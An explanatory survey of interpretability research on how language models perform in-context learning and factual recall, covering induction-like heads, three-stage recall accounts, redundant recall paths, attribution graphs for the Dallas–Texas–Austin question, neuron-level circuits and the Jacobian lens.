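The three heads' roles overlap more than those of the heads in Gemma. When Hu and colleagues used only one head and multiplied its output by five or six, the two strongest heads reached 83% and 85%. The heads seem to carry much the same information, but each one's unscaled output is too weak to determine the answer alone.

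The heads also sit much earlier than the function induction heads that Ye and colleagues found in the base version of Llama 3 8B, which are in layers 23 and 26. This fits the idea that a shift comes later when the model first has to compute a sum. But the two studies used different model versions, prompts and search methods, so the order of the steps may not fully explain the difference. One of Hu and colleagues' heads, head 1 in layer 15, has the same number as a head pictured in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. It may also take part in ordinary induction, though the matching number doesn't establish this.

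The signals from different examples tend to be negatively correlated. Hu and colleagues interpret this as self-correction, in which later examples offset errors in the signal from earlier ones. This goes beyond the weighted sum that Wang and colleagues describe, because the signal from one example would depend on the others. The evidence is only correlational, since no intervention introduces an error and checks whether later examples correct it.

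The results were similar in two 3-billion-parameter Llama models but weaker in Qwen2.5 7B. In Qwen, the best three heads reached only 29%, compared with the model's 91%, and only one showed the repeating waves. Qwen splits numbers into single digits, which may explain the difference.

In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect such small spaces. If a family of tasks varies in only a few ways, a simplified model of learning from examples needs only a few dimensions to represent the task. They add that finding such a space is not the same as finding the full circuit.

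### Matching by class

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (November 2026) tested the connection through keys more directly, on a different task. They gave Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama 3.2 3B sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and then a new sentence to label.

Gao and Gao describe a circuit in which heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence at the position of its label. Later heads, which they call readers, attend to the labels of sentences in the same class as the new one and copy them. They describe the readers as induction heads that match a class instead of a token.

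They used two kinds of swap to distinguish effects through keys from effects through values. When they swapped only the labels, the effect passed through the values at the label positions. When they changed a sentence to the other class but kept its label, the effect passed through the keys. These readers therefore use earlier information to decide where to attend, as ordinary induction heads do. The patching in Gemma established only a connection through values.

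In Llama 3.2 3B, the strongest ordinary induction heads seem to function differently from the readers, even though both match and copy. The 16 heads that scored highest on a general test of induction worked against the readers, and removing those 16 heads made the model favour the right label more strongly.

In training snapshots of OLMo 2, the ability to copy a repeated label appeared first, and the readers' preference for the right class appeared last. This order is consistent with the more abstract matching building on simpler copying, but doesn't establish it. The 7-billion-parameter version developed readers that preferred the right class, but the 1-billion-parameter version never did and never learned the task.

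## Recalling a single fact

In off-by-one addition, the examples in the prompt show the rule. The prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" has no examples and doesn't mention German, so a model can complete it only with knowledge stored in its weights during training. This raises the question of whether lower-level circuits in the proposed hierarchy help retrieve such a fact.

### From a name to an attribute

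The usual account of recall has three stages.

1. Early attention heads gather the name at its last token. "Angela" and "Merkel" each fit many people, so the model has to combine them before it can identify the person.
2. MLP layers add attributes of that person to the residual stream at the same token, such as her country, her profession and her language.
3. Later attention heads attend from the end of the prompt to the name and carry the requested attribute to the last position, where the model predicts "German".

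In a prompt like "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the name comes first, so the second stage begins before the model reaches the requested attribute.

The part about MLP layers comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). They disrupted the tokens of a name, then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. The results pointed to MLP layers at the last token of the name. As a check, they changed the weights of a single MLP layer to make the model give a chosen false answer. These edits worked best at the last token of the name and in the middle layers, which they took as evidence that the facts are stored there.

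Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the best layer to edit is often not the one where causal tracing locates the fact, so a successful edit does not show where a model stores a fact.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the fact gets from the name to the answer. They tested GPT-J and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, each on about 1,200 prompts it answered correctly. To measure the second stage, they applied the logit lens at the last token of the name and calculated what share of the top 50 tokens also appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "suit". This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In GPT-2, cancelling ten consecutive early MLP layers cut the share by about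 88%, while cancelling attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

The test of the third stage blocked attention from the last position to the name in a group of neighbouring layers. Doing this in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35–45%, in earlier layers. The model therefore seems to bring the relation ("mother tongue") to the last position first, then use it when fetching the attribute.

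In 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention layer of GPT-2 wrote an update to the last position in which the answer was the top token. At the name's position, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the heads pick it out from many candidates. Some heads also seem to store facts. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, a head's weights linked a token of the name to the answer. The roles of attention and MLP layers also vary between architectures. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) places recall mainly in early MLP layers in GPT-based models but in attention in Qwen-based ones.

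### One circuit for athletes and their sports

*Fact Finding*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2023), gives the most detailed version of the account. The team studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football, using 1,500 athletes for whom the model assigned the correct sport a probability above 50%.

Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 gather the name, and MLP layers 2 to 6 look up the sport. Head 20 in layer 16 then extracts the sport in two ways. It attends from the end of the prompt to the name and directly raises the sport's score. It also writes the sport at the last token of the name, where five other important heads read it and copy it to the end of the prompt. Recall therefore involves value composition, in which heads build on one another's output.

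The team tested the circuit by simplifying it. When they replaced everything after the lookup with a simple classifier built from the weights of head 20, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. They then gave the model just the athlete's name and removed all attention from layer 2 onwards. The simplified circuit still reached up to 94%, or 85% if it stopped after layer 6, so the lookup hardly depends on the rest of the prompt for these athletes.

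### Weak contributions that add up

The third stage suggests that the model selects one attribute and discards the others. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found a less tidy process in the same model. For prompts like "The Colosseum is in the country of", the study calculated how much each head and MLP layer directly raises the score of each possible answer. It also split each head's effect into the part that comes from the name ("The Colosseum") and the part that comes from the relation ("in the country of").

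They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads read the name and raise its attributes, such as "Italy" or "Rome". They do this whatever the prompt asks. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still raises "basketball".
- Relation heads read the relation and raise many possible answers, here many countries, regardless of the name.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers at the last position also raise many countries without favouring the right one.

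The model outputs "Italy" because the name and the relation both raise its score. Most of the individual contributions would not be enough to produce it alone.

Chughtai and colleagues explain the principle with the task of telling whether a number $n$ is divisible by six. A model could memorise the answers, or it could add up two simpler tests:

$$s(n)=[2\mid n]+[3\mid n]-1.5$$

The first bracket is 1 if the number is divisible by 2, and the second is 1 if it is divisible by 3. Otherwise, each is 0. The score is 0.5 for 12 but −0.5 for 8 and 9, so it is positive only for multiples of six. Neither test requires the other's result.

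A model can add the outputs of many shallow circuits instead of composing circuits. Adding takes fewer sequential steps, and Chughtai and colleagues speculate that this is why models learn to do it. An ability that seems to need a deep hierarchy may therefore need only several simple circuits working in parallel.

The logit difference between "Italy" and "Spain" would miss part of this, because a relation head that raises both logits equally doesn't change the difference. Chughtai and colleagues see the same gap in the recipient-naming circuit, which explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names but not how it comes to predict a name at all.

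Their account also offers a partial explanation of the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often cannot complete "B is A". The circuit adds attributes at the tokens of A and extracts B from there. Training that strengthens this route does not strengthen a route from B to A. They call this evidence indirect. The main results come from a small, hand-written set of facts, and the relation heads may depend more on the name in larger models.

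### More than one route to the same fact

These accounts leave open how many layers a model needs to recall a particular fact. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) measures this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 prompts for each model that it answered correctly with a single token.

They first located the end of the lookup with an operation they call "lock". It copies the activations at the name after a chosen layer into all higher layers, so the name gets no further processing. The lookup ends at the earliest layer after which they can lock the name and the model still answers "German".

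A second operation, "isolate", tests which of the earlier layers are necessary. It uses activations from a matching prompt with a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". For example, to test whether layers 4 and 8 are enough, the researchers would feed the initial vectors for "Angela Merkel" straight into layer 4 and the output of layer 4 into layer 8. The layers before and between them would get activations from the Gates prompt. If the model still answers "German", it did not need those layers to process Merkel's name.

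The search starts from the initial vectors and always makes the longest jump that preserves the answer. In Hochman and colleagues' example, a jump to layer 5 changes the answer to "English", so the search jumps to layer 4 instead, and from there to layer 8. The resulting sequence of layers is a path.

To look for alternative paths, they repeated the search without requiring the path to end where the normal lookup ends. The table compares the main paths with these alternatives. Layer numbers start at zero, and step counts include the initial vectors.

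| Average or share of paths | Llama, main | Llama, alternative | Qwen, main | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Last layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Size of skips, in layers | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Final state alone is not enough | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |

The average main path uses about five of Llama's 32 layers and seven of Qwen's 36. The word "non-contiguous" in the paper's title fits Qwen better than Llama, because almost 79% of Qwen's main paths skip at least one layer, compared with only a third of Llama's.

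The search found a different path for 80.1% of the prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. A path counts as different even if it shares some layers with the main one, but the alternatives run much deeper on average. Hochman and colleagues also joined the beginning of a main path to the end of the alternative for the same prompt. At least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of the prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen.

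Recalling a fact usually requires several layers, and other combinations of layers can often replace them. If the fact were stored in one place, recall should depend mostly on a single layer, and skipping that layer should make the fact unavailable. The involvement of several layers may also explain why edits succeed in unexpected places, since an edit can work by disrupting any step that recall depends on, whether or not the fact is stored there.

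The results also complicate the third stage, because later tokens must also use information from the name before the lookup is complete. When the researchers kept the finished representation of the name but replaced the earlier ones with another person's, the model often failed (last row of the table). It is also unclear whether the model identifies the person before finding the attribute. The researchers inserted activations from each path into another prompt to see whether the model would write out the full name. It did so for only 12.9% of the main paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen, though the name might be present in a form that the method cannot detect.

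Hochman and colleagues conclude that facts are stored across several layers. Their method supports the slightly weaker claim that several layers are necessary for recalling a fact. A necessary layer might store no part of the fact and only convert the name into a form that the next layer can use, which their definition of a path allows.

The researchers also caution that the model may not use the alternative paths in normal runs, even though they work when an experimenter forces the model to use them. The paths could be leftovers from training. Their depth also depends partly on the method. When the researchers fed the skipped layers earlier activations of the same name instead of another person's, Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93, though their lengths hardly changed. The search also tries only one jump at a time, so it probably misses many other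 paths.

### Whether induction heads take part

The best evidence that induction heads combine into circuits for factual recall comes from tasks in which the model must first find something in the prompt and then recall a fact about it. There is no direct evidence that they do so in the simplest case, where the model completes a single sentence from memory.

The athlete experiments provide evidence against the idea that plain recall depends on induction heads. The lookup works on a name alone, which has no earlier text to copy from. It also works without any attention after the first two layers, so it doesn't need induction heads in later layers.

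Factual recall may still use one part of the induction circuit, the previous-token heads. When a name has two tokens, the heads that combine them attend from the surname to the first name, just as previous-token heads attend to the preceding token in induction. If these are the same heads, recall and induction share a part, but neither circuit contains the other. Testing this would require finding the previous-token heads on repeated random text and then removing them during recall.

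Like induction heads, the heads that extract the attribute attend to an earlier token and raise the score of an answer, but they don't need repeated text and don't copy the token they attend to. For example, a subject head attends to "Colosseum" and raises the score of "Italy".

Copying can also compete with recall. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave Pythia and GPT-2 false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" before asking for the capital of Poland. The model can then repeat "London" or recall "Warsaw". A literal induction head would favour "London" over the stored fact.

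### Recall with examples in the prompt

When a prompt includes examples, induction heads have something to match. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) compares prompts with no, one or two examples, mainly in GPT-2 small. Its prompts combine 15 countries with 15 phrasings, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is".

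When the prompt contained no examples, head 8 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10 had the largest positive effect on the answer. Both attend to "France" and carry the country's name to the last position. At that position, "France" becomes prominent in layer 9, and "Paris" overtakes it in layer 10. Much of the lookup therefore seems to happen at the end of the prompt, later than in the three-stage account.

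Lv and colleagues attribute the change from "France" to "Paris" mainly to the MLP layer in layer 10. To separate what this layer adds from what it merely strengthens or weakens, they approximated its output $m$ as

$$m\approx b+\sum_h w_h a_h+w_r r$$

The $a_h$ are the outputs of the heads in that layer, $r$ is the residual stream that enters it, and $b$ is a constant vector. Within the plane defined by "France" and "Paris", $b$ points almost exactly from the first word to the second, with a cosine similarity of 0.946, where 1 would mean an identical direction.

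They compare this to applying a function, `get_capital(X)`. However, $b$ is the same for every country, so it can shift the prediction from countries towards capitals but cannot determine which capital. Part of that information may come from head 8 in layer 9, whose weights already map some countries to their capitals. The explanation also doesn't hold for every model. In OPT-1.3B, one MLP layer raised "London" mainly as a side effect of moving the prediction from "England" towards "not".

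With one or two examples, the same two heads still mattered most, and two heads in layer 8 became more important. Of these, head 11 also carries the country's name to the last token, so the model can begin the lookup earlier. Head 6 attends from the last token to the capital in the example. Lv and colleagues suggest that this head leads the model to answer with the name of a capital, since without examples GPT-2 small often continues with a safe choice like "not".

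They do not call any of these heads induction heads, but head 6 attends as an induction head would. In "The capital of Italy is Rome. The capital of France is", an induction head at the second "is" would attend to "Rome", the token after the first "is". Copying "Rome" would promote the wrong answer, so the head would have to supply something more general, such as the kind of word to expect. Induction heads in the recipient-naming circuit also supply something other than the token they attend to. But an attention pattern on one task does not establish that head 6 is an induction head.

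Lv and colleagues also tried to trace what makes the heads attend to the country. The influence came from many heads, each with a tiny effect, so the experiment doesn't establish whether induction heads contribute.

### Finding an item in the prompt, then recalling its category

Some tasks require both copying from the prompt and stored knowledge. Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, built a set of them called Generalized Associative Recall. A typical prompt is "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of", which the model should complete with "animal". It has to find in the prompt that Mary has a dog, then recall that a dog is an animal. This differs from two-step questions in which both facts come from memory.

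The set contains 384 tasks, including negated statements and yes-or-no questions. GPT-4, released in 2023, averaged 71.5%. Ni and colleagues looked for the circuit in Vicuna-33B, which is larger than most models in circuit research, using eight tasks it solved well. Each prompt began with one worked example. They used gradients to estimate the effect of each patch, which is much faster than running every patch.

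In the circuit for prompts like the one about Mary, information flows as follows:

1. At the second "Mary", induction heads attend to "dog" and copy information about it to that position.
2. Other heads carry this information from "Mary" to the last position.
3. There it helps to direct a further group, the predicting heads, to "dog" in the earlier sentence. These heads retrieve its category, "animal".

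The arrangement closely resembles the recipient-naming circuit in GPT-2 small, where induction heads also influence the answering heads through an intermediate group of heads. But the induction heads in Vicuna are less literal, because the token after the first "Mary" is "has", not "dog". Ni and colleagues also describe "higher-order" induction heads, which carry signals from the worked example to the new case.

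This is the best evidence that induction heads can assist recall, but it does not show that recall needs them. To test the circuit, Ni and colleagues forced groups of heads to attend entirely to the expected token, such as "dog". Forcing all the selected groups together raised accuracy considerably, in some cases to about the level of Llama 3 70B. They forced the induction heads together with the heads in step 2, so the contribution of the induction heads alone is unknown. The combined effect was smaller than that of forcing the heads that guide the predicting heads.

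The intervention also relies on the researchers to choose the right token for the model. In a milder version, they used only attention weights that other heads in the model had already produced. This raised accuracy by a smaller amount, and they still used their knowledge of the right token to select the weights.

The researchers removed only heads that signal whether a statement is true or false. On yes-or-no questions, they forced the heads for the right answer to attend as expected and removed the heads for the wrong one. Accuracy rose by 17% in Vicuna-7B, 14% in Vicuna-13B and 6% in Vicuna-33B. They did not remove the induction heads. If those heads are a working part of the larger circuit, a model without them should still complete "A dog is a kind of" but fail on the version in which it first has to find out what Mary has.

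## The capital of the state containing Dallas: a two-step answer traced in Claude

A model needs one fact from the prompt and one from memory to work out that Mary has an animal. It needs two facts from memory to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", because the prompt names neither Texas nor Austin. Texas is the bridge entity, the unstated middle answer of a two-step question. A model might first recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Or it might have learned to link "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin".

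In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the middle step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another.

### How researchers make an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers with features that are easier to interpret. At each layer $\ell$, the transcoder reads the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ and computes how active each feature is. A feature can then contribute to the output of the MLP layer at that depth and of every later one:

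$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell}$ lists the feature activations and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's approximation of the MLP layer's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training rewards a close approximation that uses few features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

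Letting a feature write to many layers makes the graphs shorter, so a graph can show fewer steps than the model takes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that each covered only one layer produced a seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" features that activated one another. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers in an 18-layer test model with the transcoder, the resulting model agreed with the original on the most likely next token only half the time. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add error terms, which are the differences between what the MLP layers wrote and what the transcoder predicted. They also fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as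 the original model on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error terms.

Fixing these quantities makes the direct influence of one feature on another easy to calculate. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, its influence on a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where the weight $w_{s\to t}$ is constant for the prompt. The total input to a feature is the sum of all the influences on it. With invented numbers, a "Texas" feature might receive 3 from "Dallas" features, 1 from "state" features and −0.5 from error terms. Its total input would be 3.5, and "Dallas" would be the main reason it is active.

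Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections. The researchers prune the graph by removing whatever has little influence on the output along any path. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes". They tried several automatic methods, but none could produce all the groupings they needed.

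The finished graph describes the corrected copy and is only a hypothesis about the model itself. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. It would therefore not show key composition of the kind induction heads use.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin" with a probability of 98%. In the attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues found two lines of processing that run in parallel and then meet:

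1. "Dallas" features, with some help from "state" features, activate a group of "Texas" features.
2. "Capital" features activate a "say a capital" group, which raises the scores of many capital cities.
3. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together raise the score of "Austin", partly directly and partly by activating a "say Austin" group.

The graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that bypasses Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut at the same time.

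The group names simplify what the features respond to. The "capital" group includes four features for the exact word and others that respond to equivalent words in Chinese, Turkish or Hindi. One "say Austin" feature activates on text about landmarks in central Texas, but the researchers put it in this group because it mainly raises the score of "Austin" on this prompt.

The third step resembles the recall of a single fact. Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path raises the scores of sports in general, another carries information about Jordan, and both support "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues found that Pythia 2.8B adds contributions together in the same way. The Dallas circuit may therefore be ordinary recall preceded by one extra step, from Dallas to Texas. To confirm this, a researcher would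 have to find the same features active on "The capital of Texas is" and show that disabling them breaks both answers.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the model itself by suppressing one group of features at a time, setting each feature to −2 times its normal value. They chose the groups and labels before measuring the results.

Suppressing "Dallas" switched off the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but had little effect on "say a capital". The model's top answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), so it still named a state capital, but the wrong one. Suppressing "capital" almost switched off "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely intact, and the model then answered "Texas" with a probability of 66%. Suppressing "say a capital" itself also made "Texas" the top answer. Suppressing "state" made little difference, and the model still answered "Austin" with a probability of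 91%.

Some of the agreement between these tests and the graph is automatic. The intervention holds the edited layers at the altered values, so changes in features within those layers have to match the graph's direct connections. The model's answers are better evidence because the intervention doesn't force them to match the graph. They support the claim that the model processes the place and the request for a capital separately, since the researchers could remove either one and keep the other.

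### Replacing Texas with other places

If the answer depends on the "Texas" features, replacing them with features for another place should change the answer to that place's capital. Lindsey and colleagues took the replacements from similar prompts, such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is", which activates "California" features. They then suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the new ones. The table shows the model's top answer and its probability.

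| Prompt that supplied the features | Features added | Strength | Answer to the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| State containing Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| State containing Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| Province containing Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| Country containing Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Empire containing Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

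The later part of the circuit therefore works for many places, including a former empire. The intervention had to be stronger when the new place was not a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for such places fit less naturally into a circuit that was processing states.

Some of the swaps are more convincing than others. Constantinople is the city most closely associated with the Byzantine Empire, so a strong enough "Byzantine" signal might produce it without any request for a capital. That explanation works less well for Sacramento and Victoria, because Los Angeles and Vancouver are better known. To produce the capitals instead, the model must combine the new place with the request for a capital that was already active.

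The "Dallas" features stayed active during the swaps, so the direct route to "Austin" was still available but did not determine the answer. The swaps don't show how much that route contributes in a normal run, because pushing the "Texas" features below zero also makes "Austin" less likely.

### The same steps in Llama's neurons

Outside researchers have traced the same question in open models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), for example, traces it in Gemma 2 2B with a public transcoder of about 2.5 million features.

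*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced the model's own neurons instead of using a transcoder. Researchers had mostly avoided this because they expected circuits of neurons to be too large and too hard to interpret. On a test of choosing singular or plural verbs in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from the neurons' activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from the output of the MLP layer, where the activations have already been mixed together. With an improved way of scoring neurons, about 200 of them reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly.

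The method scores neurons using a simplified copy of the model in which attention patterns and other nonlinear parts keep their values from the original run. A neuron's score is its activation multiplied by the effect that a small change in that activation would have on the copy's output. The calculation resembles the one for attribution graphs but needs no error terms, because the neurons belong to the model itself.

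Arora and colleagues then wrote 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons met their threshold of accounting for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely tokens. The researchers picked 23 of these whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into the six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had used: six neurons for "capital", six for "state", two for "Dallas", two for "Texas", four for "say a capital" and three for "say Austin".

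The labels are approximate here too. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". The researchers knew which groups they were looking for when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, so finding all six groups is weaker evidence than it would be if they hadn't known.

The interventions give more independent support. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed Llama's top answer for every group except "state", and intervening on "state" also had little effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed "Texas", Llama named the capitals of other states.

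The researchers varied the activation of a single neuron in layer 23, from the "say a capital" group, between zero and twice its normal value. This could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku also tended to answer with the state when Lindsey and colleagues disabled the request for a capital. In both models, the state is available as an answer when the second step fails, as one would expect if the model had already worked it out.

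The same researchers later automated the grouping in *ADAG* (2026). On the Dallas question, the program produced dozens of groups in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Many concern other states and barely affect the answer, but a few have clear effects. Intervening on a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 53%, while "Oklahoma" rose to 22% and "Atlanta" to 12%. Intervening on "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with 93% probability. Automatic grouping thus recovers the main division between the place and the request, but the collection of groups is much messier than when the neurons are sorted by hand.

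The middle step is also common in similar questions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tests an automated method on 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the bridge entity and half with a country. The method found a group of features for the bridge entity in 97 cases. In two of the other three, such a feature was present but the method had not grouped it. Suppressing the bridge entity's features lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activation raised it. This was true even for questions that the model normally got wrong, so a model can represent the right state or country and still fail to name its capital.

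### The Jacobian lens

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, and interpreting each graph takes considerable work. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a simpler way to look for intermediate answers. They used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and ran some others on Opus 4.6.

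Their Jacobian lens estimates which words an internal activation generally makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Here it records how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ would change the residual stream at the last layer. On a single prompt, these slopes would partly reflect how the model happens to be using a concept in that context. The researchers therefore average them over 1,000 prompts, over every position $t$ and over every position $t'$ from there onwards:

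$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

To read an activation $h_\ell$, they let this matrix stand in for all the later layers and then apply the model's usual last step, with the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens. The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity. The Jacobian lens corrects for differences in format between layers, so it can read earlier layers.

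The lens also gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for whatever a model can represent by combining a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. They compare it to the global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that shares a small amount of information with many processes at once. The proposal matters for the study of circuits because it holds that intermediate results have a common format that many later computations can use.

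### Swapping the middle step

In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the bridge entity is the spider. The Jacobian lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers of Sonnet 4.5, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

This swap is more precise than adding and removing whole groups of features. Let the columns of $V$ be the directions for "spider" and "ant", and let $c$ hold the amount of each in the activation $h$. The researchers exchange the two amounts, an operation written $\sigma$, and leave everything else unchanged:

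$$h_{\text{patched}}=h+V\left(\sigma(c)-c\right)$$

If an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", for example, it has 1 and 5 after the swap.

They repeated this on 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original. The model's top answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

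The method also works on steps that are not facts. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" appeared in the lens before the model answered in Chinese. Replacing "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the middle step before it has computed the answer. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the "spider" direction already contains some "8", so that the swap inserts part of the answer. In that case, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

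Another experiment tested whether J-space matters more than other ways of representing the same concept. Gurnee and colleagues estimated each bridge entity's full representation by averaging activations over several prompts that imply it. They split the result into a part inside J-space, which held about 10–15% of the variation, and the remainder. On 90 prompts, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but kept the concept's J-space values fixed, the rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect also passes through J-space.

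Longer calculations show a similar pattern. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49. In the lens, 21 reaches the top rank about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 follows roughly eight percentage points later, and 49 reaches it only in the last layers. Patching experiments support this order, indicating that the model uses these values at the same depths.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses to the work from outside experts invited by Anthropic. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, finds the main claim convincing but considers another explanation for two-step recall. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might activate a general idea of "Frenchness" and, in parallel, the idea of a capital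 city. Their sum could point to Paris without the model computing France as an intermediate answer. Swapping "France" for another country would still change the answer, because the swap would also change the Frenchness in "Paris".

Nanda considers this unlikely in Claude, because swapping the middle step in the relevant layers works much better than swapping the answer. But when Nanda and two colleagues tried to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, swapping the answer always worked better, though swapping the middle step had some effect. Nanda thinks this is because their questions were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris, whose representations are closely related. They also failed to replicate the arithmetic result, perhaps because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model. They did replicate the result for words in other languages. So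 far, the clearest evidence for a separate middle step in these experiments comes from Anthropic's own models.

The Jacobian lens also shows less about circuits than an attribution graph does. As Nanda points out, it identifies the values a model is working with but not how the model computes them. It can show that "spider" comes before "8", but not which heads and MLP layers connect the two, or whether those components are also involved in simple recall.

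### One concept as input to many operations

If circuits share a common format, a later circuit should be able to use a concept regardless of which earlier circuit produced it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues prompted Sonnet 4.5 for different facts about the same thing, such as the capital, language and continent of France. They then made the same swap of concepts, from "France" to "China", for every prompt, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

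The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 12 swaps per question. The model gave the intended answer in 76 of 192 cases (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%). The same swap can therefore redirect several different operations, but not reliably.

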